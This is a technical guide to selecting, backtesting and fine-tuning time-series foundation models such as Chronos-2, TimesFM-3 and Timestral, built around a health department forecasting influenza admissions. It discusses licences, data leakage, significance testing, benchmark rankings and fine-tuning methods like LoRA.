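| Model (developer) | Date | Parameters | Inputs | Outputs | Licence or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral (Mistral) | Oct 2026 | 5M, 28M, 123M or 209M | Several series, past and known-future covariates | 21 quantiles, 1% to 99% | Downloadable weights |
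| t0-gamma (The Forecasting Company) | Oct 2026 | 256M | Several series, past and known-future covariates | 21 quantiles, 1% to 99% | Downloadable weights, code under Apache 2.0 |
| t0-beta (The Forecasting Company) | Sept 2026 | 256M | As t0-gamma | As t0-gamma | As t0-gamma |
| Granite PatchTST-FM-r2 (IBM) | Sept 2026 | 385M | Version r1: 8,192 steps for context and horizon together | Version r1: 99 quantiles | "Commercial-friendly" licence |
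| TimesFM-3 (Google) | Aug 2026 | 330M | Up to 32 series, past and known-future covariates | 9 quantiles, 10% to 90% | Weights for non-commercial, non-production use |
| TiRex-2 (NXAI) | July 2026 | 38.4M, plus 44.1M for several series | Several series, past and known-future covariates | Evenly spaced quantiles | Public code |
| Toto 2.0 (Datadog) | June 2026 | 4M to 2.5B | Several series | 9 quantiles, 10% to 90% | Apache 2.0 |
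| TimeGPT-2.1 (Nixtla) | By Feb 2026 | Not published | Several series | Point forecasts and intervals | Paid service or private installation |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | Oct 2025 | 120M | Several series, past and known-future covariates | Quantiles from 1% to 99% | Downloadable weights and code |
| Moirai 2.0 (Salesforce) | 2025 | 11.4M | One series at a time | Quantiles | Downloadable weights |

*M = million, B = billion. Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that allows commercial use.*

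The IBM entries come from IBM Research's *IBM releases SOTA Granite Time Series PatchTST-FM-r2 model with commercial-friendly license* (2026) and, for the previous version, IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card*. The field moves so fast that any such list is out of date within weeks. Petralia and colleagues' October 2026 comparison also includes Falcon-2.0, EXAONE-Forecast and several other models.

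### What should decide the choice

Covariates narrow the choice of model most. A department that wants to use wastewater measurements and holiday dates needs a model that accepts both kinds of covariate, which leaves Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, t0 and Timestral. If it has only admissions data, it can consider any model in the table.

A context of 8,192 steps covers 157 years of weekly data, so context length rarely matters for weekly series. It matters a great deal for hourly series, where the same number of steps covers only 341 days, less than a full year. Timestral's second training stage used contexts of 32,768 steps, or almost four years of hourly values.

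Licences can rule out an otherwise ideal model. Google's terms for TimesFM-3 exclude production use as well as commercial use (van Weelie, 2026, *Google releases TimesFM-3*). A weekly forecast that determines staffing is production use in the ordinary sense, even in a public health department, which is not a business. The department could test TimesFM-3 but should not rely on it without Google's permission. These terms cover the model's weights, while Google's code for it has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so users have to check both.

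Among these models, only the largest versions of Toto 2.0 need powerful hardware. Timestral's largest model takes about a tenth of a second per forecast on eight threads of an ordinary server processor, and Chronos-2 also runs without a graphics card. IBM Research recommends TTM-r3, one of its own compact models, for running many forecasts on a processor alone.

Weekly totals for a whole region are often public, so a hosted service is a convenient way to forecast them. Nixtla's *TimeGPT stable release, now available for everyone* advertises a free trial. Counts for small areas can identify patients, and a department that may not send them out needs downloadable weights or Nixtla's private installation. A department that runs a model locally also has to maintain the software. For example, versions of the t0 package before 0.6.0 load t0-gamma without an error but produce worse forecasts because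 they apply the wrong scaling conventions.

The department has two covariates, needs a model for production use and must keep its data in the building. That leaves Chronos-2, TiRex-2, t0-gamma and Timestral, provided each checkpoint's licence permits the use. On GIFT-Eval, t0-gamma's average error is within 1% of that of Timestral's largest model, and Chronos-2's is about 6% higher. Such differences on other people's data are a weak reason to prefer one model over another for 156 weeks of influenza admissions.

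## Testing whether the pretraining helps on your series

The department can test whether any of its four remaining candidate models forecasts its admissions better than exponential smoothing by having each method forecast past admissions and comparing the results with what happened. Each forecast must use only information that existed at the time. Rankings based on other people's data aren't enough to establish this.

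### The backtest

A *backtest* makes forecasts from successive past dates, using only the data available on each date, and compares them with what happened next. The department could hold back the last of its three years of data. Each model would use weeks 1 to 104 to forecast weeks 105 to 108, then add week 105 and forecast weeks 106 to 109, and so on until the data run out. That makes 49 forecast dates and 196 errors per model. A foundation model needs no training between dates, so its backtest takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer. ARIMA and exponential smoothing need refitting at each date, as they would in real use.

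Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, note that most studies use many series but split each one into training and test periods only once. Such a test covers many kinds of data but little variation in conditions over time. The choice of datasets can also skew the results. In an analysis they cite by Roque and colleagues, choosing just four favourable datasets could make 46% of models look like the best available.

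The department should put as much effort into the baselines as into the foundation model. It needs the seasonal naive forecast. It also needs a forecast that repeats the latest value, because influenza seasons start earlier in some years than in others. ARIMA and exponential smoothing should be included, with settings chosen by a proper search. So should a model trained on the department's own data, such as decision trees fitted to all fifty regions, since pretraining is supposed to make training one unnecessary. Hyndman advises asking whether the statistical methods got the advantages that made them strong in earlier studies, such as cross-validation and averaging several models. The department can average the ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts with one line of code.

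The department should then score each number of weeks ahead separately. Suppose the backtest gives these average errors, in admissions:

| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 10 | 16 | 24 | 34 | 21 |
| Exponential smoothing | 13 | 19 | 25 | 31 | 22 |

A foundation model can win on average and still forecast less accurately than exponential smoothing four weeks ahead. In that case, exponential smoothing is the better choice for a department that has to fix its staff rota that far in advance. According to *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026), the first GIFT-Eval results included cases in which foundation models degraded over long horizons.

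### Is the difference larger than the noise?

An average gap of one admission may be luck. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each forecast date $t$, let $d_t$ be the difference between two methods' errors, averaged over the four weeks. With $n$ dates and a horizon of $h$, the statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/n}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k,$$

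where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $\hat\gamma_k$ its covariance with its own value $k$ dates earlier. The covariances are there because forecasts from consecutive weeks share three of their four target weeks, so 49 dates contain much less than 49 independent pieces of evidence. For small samples, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

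and comparing it with a *t* distribution. For the department $c$ is 0.93, and a corrected value beyond about ±2.01 is significant at the 5% level.

It is better to work out beforehand what the test could detect at all. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, did this with a *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the test would find four times in five:

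$$\text{MDE} = \frac{t_{0.975,\,n-1}+t_{0.80,\,n-1}}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

If $\hat\sigma$ is 20 admissions, the department's 49 dates give a minimum detectable effect of about 9 admissions. The one-admission gap in the table is far smaller, so the department would have learned only that the two methods do not differ greatly.

The formula also doesn't account for differences between winters. The test year contains only one, and a method that handled an early, sharp peak well may do badly with a late, flat one. Adding data from the other regions helps less than you would expect from the larger sample, because those regions went through the same winter.

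### How a corrected value slips in

Suppose that on January 10 the wastewater file showed a virus level of 40 for the latest week because half of the treatment plants had not yet reported. By March the corrected figure for that week was 70. If the department runs its backtest in summer from the current file, the forecast dated January 10 uses the 70, so the model picks up a steep rise and correctly forecasts a surge. In the real January it would have had the 40 and might have forecast nothing unusual. The backtest score is therefore better than the department will achieve in use, and the output shows no sign of the error.

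*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, calls this *feature leakage* and recommends rebuilding every input as it stood on the forecast date, including any revisions made by then. That requires an archive of each week's file. Without one, the department can leave out the most recent weeks of wastewater data at each forecast date and use only values old enough to have settled. This understates the covariate's usefulness, which is safer than overstating it. Covariates treated as known in advance need the same care. A backtest with temperature should use the weather forecast issued on the forecast date, since the observed temperature came later.

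A test of t0-beta on Texas electricity prices shows both good and bad practice. The Forecasting Company reports that the energy modelling firm Macrocosm issued each forecast at nine in the morning for the following day, using 21 covariates as they stood at that hour. The average error was $14.46 per megawatt-hour, against $23.57 for repeating the latest complete day's prices. In simulated trading on the forecasts, Macrocosm made $14.9 million, while a strategy that always bet on falling prices, without any forecast, made $11.8 million. The forecast errors are good evidence, but the profit is much weaker evidence because Macrocosm picked each model's trading strategy after seeing the results for the whole period, which is another form of leakage.

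### Leakage through the training data

A pretrained model's training data may contain information about the test values, even if the department handles its own files carefully. Most obviously, the developer's collection may include the test series itself, which could easily happen with influenza counts because they are public.

Checking dataset names doesn't rule out overlap between training and test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the name "Solar", which appears in both the Chronos training data and GIFT-Eval's test data. The Chronos data cover solar output for all US states at 5-minute and hourly intervals, while the GIFT-Eval data cover only Alabama, at intervals from ten minutes to a week, and came through a different repository. TiRex's developers noticed the shared name and left the dataset out of training, but found it difficult to verify whether the data were the same.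 Other datasets appear under several names, and one is a copy of part of another with every value divided by 1,000.

Benchmark reuse also makes models harder to compare. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues examined 22 published models and found no sign that any developer had tested a model on its own training data. But developers often trained their models on datasets that others used for testing. Only 6% of the datasets analysed (401, by Hyndman's count) had not been used to train any of the 22 models. Comparing all these models on a familiar public dataset therefore probably gives some of them an advantage.

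Leakage can also happen when the training data excludes the test series but includes related series from the same dates. In an experiment described by Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast the use of Madrid's metro in 2024. The average error was 439 when the training data for buses, trains and roads ended on the same date as the metro data. It fell by 43%, to 248, when the training data also included bus, train and road figures from the test period, which a real forecaster would not have had.

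That was a small collection of closely related series. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested a case where few of the series were related to the target. They trained a small transformer ten times on each of two collections of 484 series, which included seven stock indices but not the S&P 500. The indices ended in December 2019 in one collection and in December 2020 in the other, so only the second overlapped with the crash of early 2020. The models then forecast the S&P 500 through the crash. Up to May 1, the average error was 190 index points with the overlap and 217 without it, and the overlap helped in eight of the ten pairs of runs. After that there was no difference. The seven indices included the Dow Jones, which moves very much like the S&P 500, so it was easier for the overlap to help here. Nobody has measured the effect in a full-sized foundation model.

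Influenza forecasts can have the same problem, because neighbouring regions peak within weeks of each other. Less obviously related series could also reveal when influenza peaked. For example, TimesFM-3's training data include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, and people presumably read about influenza when they have it.

There is also no reliable way to detect leakage from outside. With language models, researchers look for test passages that the model predicts suspiciously well. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites an audit called TSFMAudit, which found such detectors unreliable for time series. A very low error often means only that the series is smooth or the model generalises well.

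### Testing on data that did not exist

The reliable remedy is to test on data from after the model's release. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues want benchmarks in general to follow a similar rule, under which developers may train on any data but the test uses only observations from after the training data of every model in the comparison ends.

Nicolaysen's study shows what it takes to follow the rule. He forecast the carbon intensity of electricity (the CO₂ emitted per kilowatt-hour) in nine Nordic price zones, 96 hours ahead. He compared the foundation models with a seasonal ARIMA model and gradient-boosted trees that he had published earlier and left unchanged. He timestamped the design, the analysis code and the minimum detectable effect before producing any foundation-model forecast. One test covered 2025, which the foundation models' training data might include. The other covered only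 dates after Timestral's release on October 15, 2026.

| Method | 2025 (361 dates) | After release (14 dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA | 7.56 | 9.33 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 7.35 | 9.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.40 | 8.49 |
| Timestral, 5M | 6.25 | 8.42 |
| Timestral, 209M | 6.21 | 8.01 |

*Average error as a percentage of the actual value, averaged over the nine zones; lower is better.*

On the 2025 data, all three foundation models beat both baselines by much more than chance would explain, and they beat ARIMA in every zone. The ranking was the same on the 14 dates after the release date, but the largest gap was 1.33 percentage points, smaller than the minimum detectable effect of 2.99. Under his own rule, Nicolaysen recorded all six comparisons as "not determined", although four had p-values below 0.05.

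The verdict holds even though the threshold may look too strict. He had estimated it from the gap between the two baselines, which fluctuated more than the gaps that mattered, but putting the 2025 fluctuations of those gaps into the same formula still gives thresholds of 1.9 to 2.5 points. If leakage had produced the foundation models' lead, we would expect the lead to be smaller on the new data. It was not significantly smaller, but with only 14 dates, a moderate decrease would have been hard to detect.

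Nicolaysen now issues and timestamps forecasts every day for a later analysis. The department can do the same with almost no extra work by saving each week's forecasts from every candidate before the outcome is known. Evidence will build slowly, since a winter has only about 25 weekly dates. With the same $\hat\sigma$ of 20, the department could reliably detect a difference of about 14 admissions from that many dates.

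Live benchmarks do the same thing on a large scale. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that accepts forecasts only before the outcomes exist. At the time of the paper, the platform covered 186 energy series and more than 5,000 rounds. Another, Impermanent, uses activity on the software site GitHub.

### What the public benchmarks report

The two benchmarks that developers cite most, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, are static, meaning they use fixed historical data. GIFT-Eval has 97 configurations, which combine 23 datasets with different sampling frequencies and horizons. fev-bench has 100 tasks, 42 of them with covariates. It reports a *skill score*, the percentage by which a model's quantile loss is lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

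| Model | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.4557 | 0.6668 | 48.7% |
| Granite PatchTST-FM | 0.4672 | 0.6846 | – |
| t0-beta | 0.4738 | 0.6865 | 46.7% |
| Toto 2.0 (2.5B) | 0.4759 | 0.6956 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 | 0.4781 | 0.6973 | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 | – | – | 47.3% |

*September 2026. GIFT-Eval scores are relative to the seasonal naive forecast, lower being better; for skill, higher is better. A dash means that the comparison listed no score among its leaders.*

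The Forecasting Company, which makes t0-beta, compiled these figures. A month later, Mistral's Timestral took the lead in evaluations that Mistral ran itself, as is common in this field. The largest Timestral model ranked first among 83 comparable entries on GIFT-Eval, 37 on fev-bench and 35 on TIME, a newer benchmark. Mistral submitted the results to the GIFT-Eval and TIME leaderboards.

A model's average score over the 100 tasks in fev-bench is a weak guide to its performance on any one of them. t0-beta has a better average than the largest Toto 2.0 and beats it on 29 of the 42 tasks with covariates, but on only 17 of the 58 without. Chronos-2 has a slightly better average than t0-beta but loses to it on 43 tasks. fev-bench publishes the task-by-task scores behind these counts, so a department can look only at tasks that resemble its own, such as weekly counts with a yearly season. Toto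 2.0's training data included no public series, so its scores are less exposed to direct leakage than most.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the best-known attempt to check static benchmark rankings against live data, scored eight foundation models and four simple methods on ten public data streams during June 2026. Most of the foundation models beat ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast, but their ranking by CRPS was nearly the reverse of their ranking on the static benchmarks. Moirai 2.0 and the first version of Toto led on CRPS, Chronos-2 ranked well below them, and TimesFM-2.5, the predecessor of TimesFM-3, ranked below ARIMA. On squared error, TimesFM-2.5 ranked first and Toto last, below even the seasonal naive forecast.

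Wen and colleagues' own later data cast doubt on their view that the reversal is mainly due to how well the models cope with changing conditions. In weekly CRPS rankings for the four weeks after June, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS took turns in first place, roughly as one would expect from the static benchmarks. One month and ten datasets are too few to establish an order. Oddly, some of the models with the best point forecasts had some of the worst distributions, possibly because of how the benchmark's software handled their quantiles. The study is stronger evidence that live rankings change than that static rankings are wrong.

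### Simple patterns that the models miss

Averages can also hide failures on very easy series. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, built SimpleTimeBench to find them. It generates 1,024 artificial series from each of 28 processes, including straight lines, exponential growth, sine waves, pure noise and random walks, with a context of 208 steps and a horizon of 48. The right forecast is obvious in each case, though for noise it is only the average and the spread. They tested Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai on the series alone, with an unrelated covariate, and with a perfect leading indicator, which was a copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so the context contained the entire answer.

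Chronos-2 did best overall and continued straight lines almost perfectly, with 1% of the error of a forecast that repeats the historical average. On exponential growth, its error was 63% below that of repeating the last value, but the true increases at each step were 1.9 times as large as the ones it forecast. All three models' forecasts of trends and cycles were biased towards the historical average. This matters in an epidemic because early growth is close to exponential, and a forecast that rises too slowly leaves too few beds.

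The leading indicator hardly helped. On random walks, Chronos-2's error relative to repeating the last value fell from 1.02 without the indicator to 0.98 with it. A model that used the copied values in the indicator would have had an error close to zero. Yet when Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied the same information as a covariate with known future values, Chronos-2 forecast nearly perfectly. The difficulty is specific to covariates that are known only up to the present but help predict later values, as wastewater measurements do.

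Chronos-2 also gained less than DLinear from a covariate on real data. Water passing one gauge on the Delaware River reaches another, 100 miles downstream, about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream gauge reduced Chronos-2's MASE by 5.9%, from 7.16 to 6.74. For DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters trained for a few minutes on this river, the reduction was 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69. The two ended up nearly level, so Chronos-2's better use of the river's own past made up for its smaller gain from the covariate. In a contrived test with Nvidia's share price, where the covariate contained the future price, DLinear's error fell by 62% and Chronos-2's by 6%.

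These results suggest a workaround. If wastewater leads admissions by two weeks, the department can shift the wastewater series forward two weeks and enter it as a covariate whose next two values are known. Chronos-2 should then be able to use it for the first two weeks of the four-week horizon. Real lead times vary, so the department would need to check this in the backtest.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues also tested whether further training would fix the failures. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series alone improved several error measures on such series by more than half, and fine-tuning it on leading indicators reduced errors on those by 17% to 24%. So the architecture can represent both patterns. But gains on one kind of pattern came with losses on others, and fine-tuning on all 28 processes together improved percentage error by a median of only 4.6%. They suspect a limit in the architecture,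 but say that longer or different training might help. They did not test TimesFM-3, t0 or Timestral, so users of those models would need to run the public test themselves.

### Share prices and national income

Daily share returns are about as hard to forecast as any series, because traders act on any pattern they find. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026) compared six foundation models with five neural networks trained separately on each of five large US shares. The models forecast returns 20 trading days ahead from ten successive dates. Returns were measured in two ways for each share, making ten tasks, and foundation models did best on eight of them.

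The eight wins are weaker evidence for pretraining when the models are compared with the simplest baseline, a forecast of zero return every day. In the published tests, only two models beat it significantly, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Google, each with a p-value of 0.042. Neither result would remain significant after a correction for the number of tests. The wins themselves are also in doubt, because TimesFM-2.5 has a lower error on Apple than a simple autoregressive model but a worse skill score against the same zero forecast, which is impossible if the dates were the same. A foundation model may still save the work of training a network for each share, although neither is likely to predict much.

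The result for New Zealand's gross domestic product was much more favourable, perhaps too favourable. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tests forecasts of quarterly growth, made one quarter ahead, from 1999 to 2024. The middle-sized version of Moirai had a MASE of 0.34 on national GDP, against 1.05 for ARIMA and 1.01 for repeating the last value. TimeGPT also scored 1.05, no better than the simple methods.

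Moirai's lead was just as large in 2020 to 2022, when its errors were only a third as large as the baselines'. Moirai could not have predicted a lockdown from earlier growth figures, so errors this small suggest leakage or a fault in the backtest. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included their series.

They also compared Moirai with two models from the country's central bank, for 2009 to 2019. Moirai's typical error was 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.49 and 0.63 for the bank's models. They conclude that Moirai performs about as well as the bank's models, but their significance tests compare each model only with ARIMA, not with each other. The comparison also seems to have the problem of corrected values, because the bank made its forecasts at the time from early figures, while Moirai's context came from a series published years later.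 Jetwiriyanon and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can spoil a comparison.

### Do foundation models beat simple methods?

The sceptics' main objection, made by Hyndman, is that pretrained models are compared with weak statistical baselines. He draws on Christoph Bergmeir, who checked the published results for a 2024 article with the phrase "Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped" in its title. Hyndman adds that leakage makes public leaderboards increasingly unreliable and that averages hide how well a model forecasts the kind of series a given organisation has.

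shako (2026), in *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, makes a different argument. The author, who has built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, accepts that the newest models beat statistical baselines on fev-bench but thinks the margin small: about a third less error than the seasonal naive forecast, after training on millions of series. On this view, time series contain far less shared structure than language does. The patterns that do transfer come from benchmark builders' habit of collecting tame, forecastable series.

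Developers defend pretraining by pointing to their models' scores and arguing that what the models learn transfers to new series. Mistral, for example, argues that pretraining carries patterns into fields where data are scarce. Some evidence supports the view that there are patterns to transfer. *Zero Shot Time Series Forecasting* compared four time series models with models pretrained on text, audio and images, using nine datasets. Pretraining on time series gave the best forecasts on most of them, although the text model GPT was surprisingly close and sometimes did better.

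The newer results settle part of this by showing that the best foundation models clearly beat the seasonal naive forecast. shako wrote in March that they still did worse than it on a number of series, but by September t0-beta beat it on all 100 fev-bench tasks. The estimate of a third has held up, at least for point forecasts, since TimesFM-3's relative MASE of 0.667 on GIFT-Eval is a third lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

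But the seasonal naive forecast is easy to beat. In Nicolaysen's 2025 data, Timestral's largest model had 32% less error than repeating the previous week, but only 18% less than seasonal ARIMA and 15% less than the boosted trees. A user who already runs a decent model should expect an improvement nearer the smaller figures, and perhaps less. Nicolaysen's ARIMA model had the same structure in all nine zones and forecast from the last 45 days, while the foundation models had 341 days of context. Bergmeir and Hyndman could fairly object that a better-tuned model, or an average of several, might have closed some of the gap. Nobody has yet answered that objection with a large test on data from after the models' release.

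The sceptics' argument that foundation models are expensive and slow has weakened. Hyndman describes statistical models as cheap and fast, and says foundation models add delay and dependence on a supplier. This criticism applies more to a hosted service than to a small downloadable model. On a laptop-class processor, Timestral's largest version forecast all nine zones in 1.8 seconds, while fitting the ARIMA model took 17.8 seconds. Hyndman's point that statistical models are easier to explain still holds. A health department can show a hospital manager how exponential smoothing arrived at its forecast, which is a good reason to keep using it if the backtest finds no difference beyond noise.

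## Deciding whether to fine-tune, and how

If none of the department's four candidate models forecasts well enough unmodified, the department can adapt one to its own data. The smallest change is to improve the context and leave the parameters as they are. The department can also retrain anything from the last layer to the whole network. More retraining lets the model learn more from the department's data, including patterns found only in those 156 weeks.

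### Related series as examples

The department's three years of history already fit into any current model's context, so a longer context would not help. Related series can add information that the department's own history lacks. *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Das, Faw and colleagues, 2024) describes giving such series to Google's TimesFM as examples. For example, to forecast traffic on one highway, the user supplies last week's counts for that highway together with counts from other highways and other weeks. The examples show the model how series of this kind tend to continue.

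A model has to be trained to use examples in its context. Several rising lines joined end to end look like one zigzag series, so Das and colleagues put a separator token after each example. They continued TimesFM's pretraining on contexts of 50 examples, each up to 640 values long. They call the method in-context fine-tuning, although the model's parameters don't change when the user makes a forecast.

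The comparison used 18 public datasets that the model had not seen. A version of TimesFM that could read 2,048 past values instead of 512 had 1% less error than the original. Putting four examples in the input, which takes about the same space as the longer history, reduced the error by 3%, and 50 examples reduced it by 7%. Fine-tuning every parameter separately for each dataset reduced it by 4%. Fine-tuning did better than the examples on large datasets such as Australian electricity demand, but worse on small ones such as yearly tourism figures.

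None of the department's candidates works quite this way. The closest equivalent is to group a region with others in Chronos-2, which takes little work to try in the backtest.

### Training only the output layer

*SIFT* (2026) defines *linear probing* as training only the last layer, which produces the forecast values, and freezing everything before it. This can correct a consistent error, such as four-week-ahead forecasts that are always 10% too low. It is less likely to help if the frozen layers never learned the relevant pattern.

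Training only the output layer can be almost as accurate as updating every parameter. *Multi-Scale Finetuning for Encoder-based Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists 24 test errors for each of several methods, and training only the output layer gave errors 1.5% higher on average.

### Low-rank adaptation

In the same 24 tests, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) had an error 0.4% lower than updating everything. It has become the standard compromise. Each layer of a transformer multiplies its input $x$ by matrices of learned numbers. Full fine-tuning replaces such a matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, where every entry of $\Delta W$ is free to change. LoRA freezes $W$ and forces the change to be a product of two thin matrices:

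$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

Here $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the user chooses the rank $r$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The matrix $A$ compresses the $k$ input numbers into $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those into $d$ outputs. With a rank of 1, training can only add one fixed pattern to the layer's output, in an amount that depends on the input, while a rank of 8 allows mixtures of eight patterns. The method relies on the assumption that a model that already forecasts many kinds of series needs only a few new patterns to adapt to one more.

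$B$ contains $dr$ numbers and $A$ contains $rk$, so together they have $r(d+k)$ numbers to train. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 numbers, or 1.6% of the 1,048,576 in the full matrix.

*Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) gives the usual starting values, which are random numbers for $A$ and zeros for $B$. Since $BA$ is then zero, the model starts out making exactly its zero-shot forecasts. Starting with zeros in both matrices would not work, as the gradients show. These are the quantities that tell the training procedure how to change each number to reduce the loss $L$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, then for one input

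$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,g\,(Ax)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}g\,x^{\top}.$$

When $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero in the first step but the gradient for $B$ is not, so $B$ changes first and $A$ starts changing in the next step. If both started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and neither would change.

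After training, the user can add the product of the two small matrices to $W$, which leaves the model no larger or slower than before. The department could instead keep one frozen model and, for each disease, a separate pair of these matrices for each layer.

Forecasters adopted LoRA from language models. According to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), an early study by Gupta and colleagues applied it to Lag-Llama, Moirai and Chronos, and improved forecasts of vital signs for sepsis patients in intensive care. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) tried ranks of 4, 16 and 64 with Chronos, got similarly good results, and therefore recommends a rank of 4 or 16 when data are limited. A more recent variant, in *Text-Conditioned Low-Rank Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models for Multimodal Forecasting*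 (2026), generates new matrices for each forecast instead of learning one pair for all forecasts.

LoRA trains few parameters relative to the size of the whole model, but many relative to the length of a short series. If a model has 24 layers with four such matrices each, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 1.6 million parameters, which the department would be fitting to 156 counts.

### Pruning before tuning

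*Less is More* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of parameters differently, by removing the channels that don't matter for the task and fine-tuning only the rest. The paper found that much of a foundation model is inactive on any one dataset. In Chronos and Time-MoE, for example, 20% to 60% of the channels in the feed-forward layers (the layers between the attention steps) were never active. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts these channels anyway, which gives it more ways to overfit.

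They score channel $i$ by how much the forecasting loss changes without it:

$$s_i = \left|L(\text{model without channel } i) - L(\text{full model})\right|.$$

Calculating each channel's score exactly would take a separate run for every channel, so the pruning method estimates the scores from gradients. It goes through the training data in batches, keeps a moving average of each score and removes a few of the lowest-scoring channels each time.

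Across seven models, pruning and fine-tuning gave better forecasts than fine-tuning alone in 83% of tests. The average reduction in error ranged from 1.0% to 4.4%, depending on the model, and the largest single reduction was 22.8%. In the worst case, pruning made the forecasts 1% worse. Zhao and colleagues also compared the models with PatchTST, a network of only 500,000 parameters trained from scratch on the same data. Chronos-Bolt beat PatchTST in 80% of tests after fine-tuning alone and in 95% after pruning and fine-tuning. But even with pruning, three of the seven models did worse than PatchTST in most tests.

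These tests used electricity and weather records with tens of thousands of time steps. The department would have to judge each channel's importance from three winters, and could remove one that is needed in a fourth. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) recommends stress-testing compressed models under such changes in behaviour.

### Updating every parameter, and TimeGPT's controls

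Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, suits large datasets that differ a lot from the pretraining data. It uses the most memory and is the easiest method to get wrong.

TimeGPT's users control fine-tuning only through three settings. `finetune_steps` sets how many training iterations Nixtla runs on the user's series before forecasting. `finetune_depth` ranges from 1, which adjusts a small set of parameters, to 5, which adjusts all of them. The third setting is the loss function. Nixtla's *Fine-tuning with a Specific Loss Function* lists a proprietary default that is robust to outliers, along with standard measures such as absolute, squared and percentage error. Percentage error is a poor choice for influenza admissions, because a summer week with no admissions means dividing by zero.

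Nixtla's *Controlling the Level of Fine-Tuning* illustrates depth on one monthly series of airline passengers, with five steps of tuning and the last 24 months held back for testing:

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 22.7 | 17.9 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 28.7 |

Nixtla concludes that a depth of 2 is best here and that greater depths overfit. This is plausible, but the evidence is a single series and a single test window, and Nixtla used that window both to choose the depth and to measure the result. The example also omits the zero-shot error. Nixtla's guide for R users includes it in another example, where the error on the last 24 hours of some electricity series was 4.35 without tuning, 4.08 after 100 steps and 3.88 after 100 steps at a depth of 2.

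Users can't select which parameters Nixtla adjusts. According to the tuning service's specification, *Foundational Time Series Model Multi Series Finetuning*, they also can't set the learning rate (the size of each training step), supply a validation set (data held back to check progress), or have training stop when the error on that set starts to rise. The service returns the tuned model's ID and some counts of the data processed, but not how the error changed during training. To find out whether 20 steps would have been better than 50, a user has to tune again with 20 and compare the two models in a backtest. Nixtla stores up to 50 tuned models for reuse, according to its *Re-using fine-tuned models*.

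Users can do all of this with downloadable models. Unit8's *Fine-Tuning PyTorch Models and Foundation Models*, from the documentation for the free Python library Darts, shows how to list a network's parameters by name, unfreeze only some of them, set the learning rate and keep the version with the lowest validation error. IBM's recipe for its own models also uses a validation set to decide when to stop training early. Mistral offers fine-tuning of Timestral through a service called Forge.

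### What the comparisons found

In the broadest comparison, *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) tested Chronos-Bolt and Moirai on 30 public datasets and found little benefit from fine-tuning. LoRA improved on the best zero-shot forecast on 16 datasets, but the median improvement was only 0.6%. It reduced the error by more than 5% on only 3 datasets and raised it by more than 5% on 11. The increases were largest on short series. On weekly data with 227 training values, MASE rose 52%, from 0.509 to 0.772. Full fine-tuning beat the zero-shot forecast on 9 datasets and occasionally failed completely. After tuning on a small part of a monthly hospital series, the largest Moirai model had a MASE above 20, compared with 1.22 for the best zero-shot forecast.

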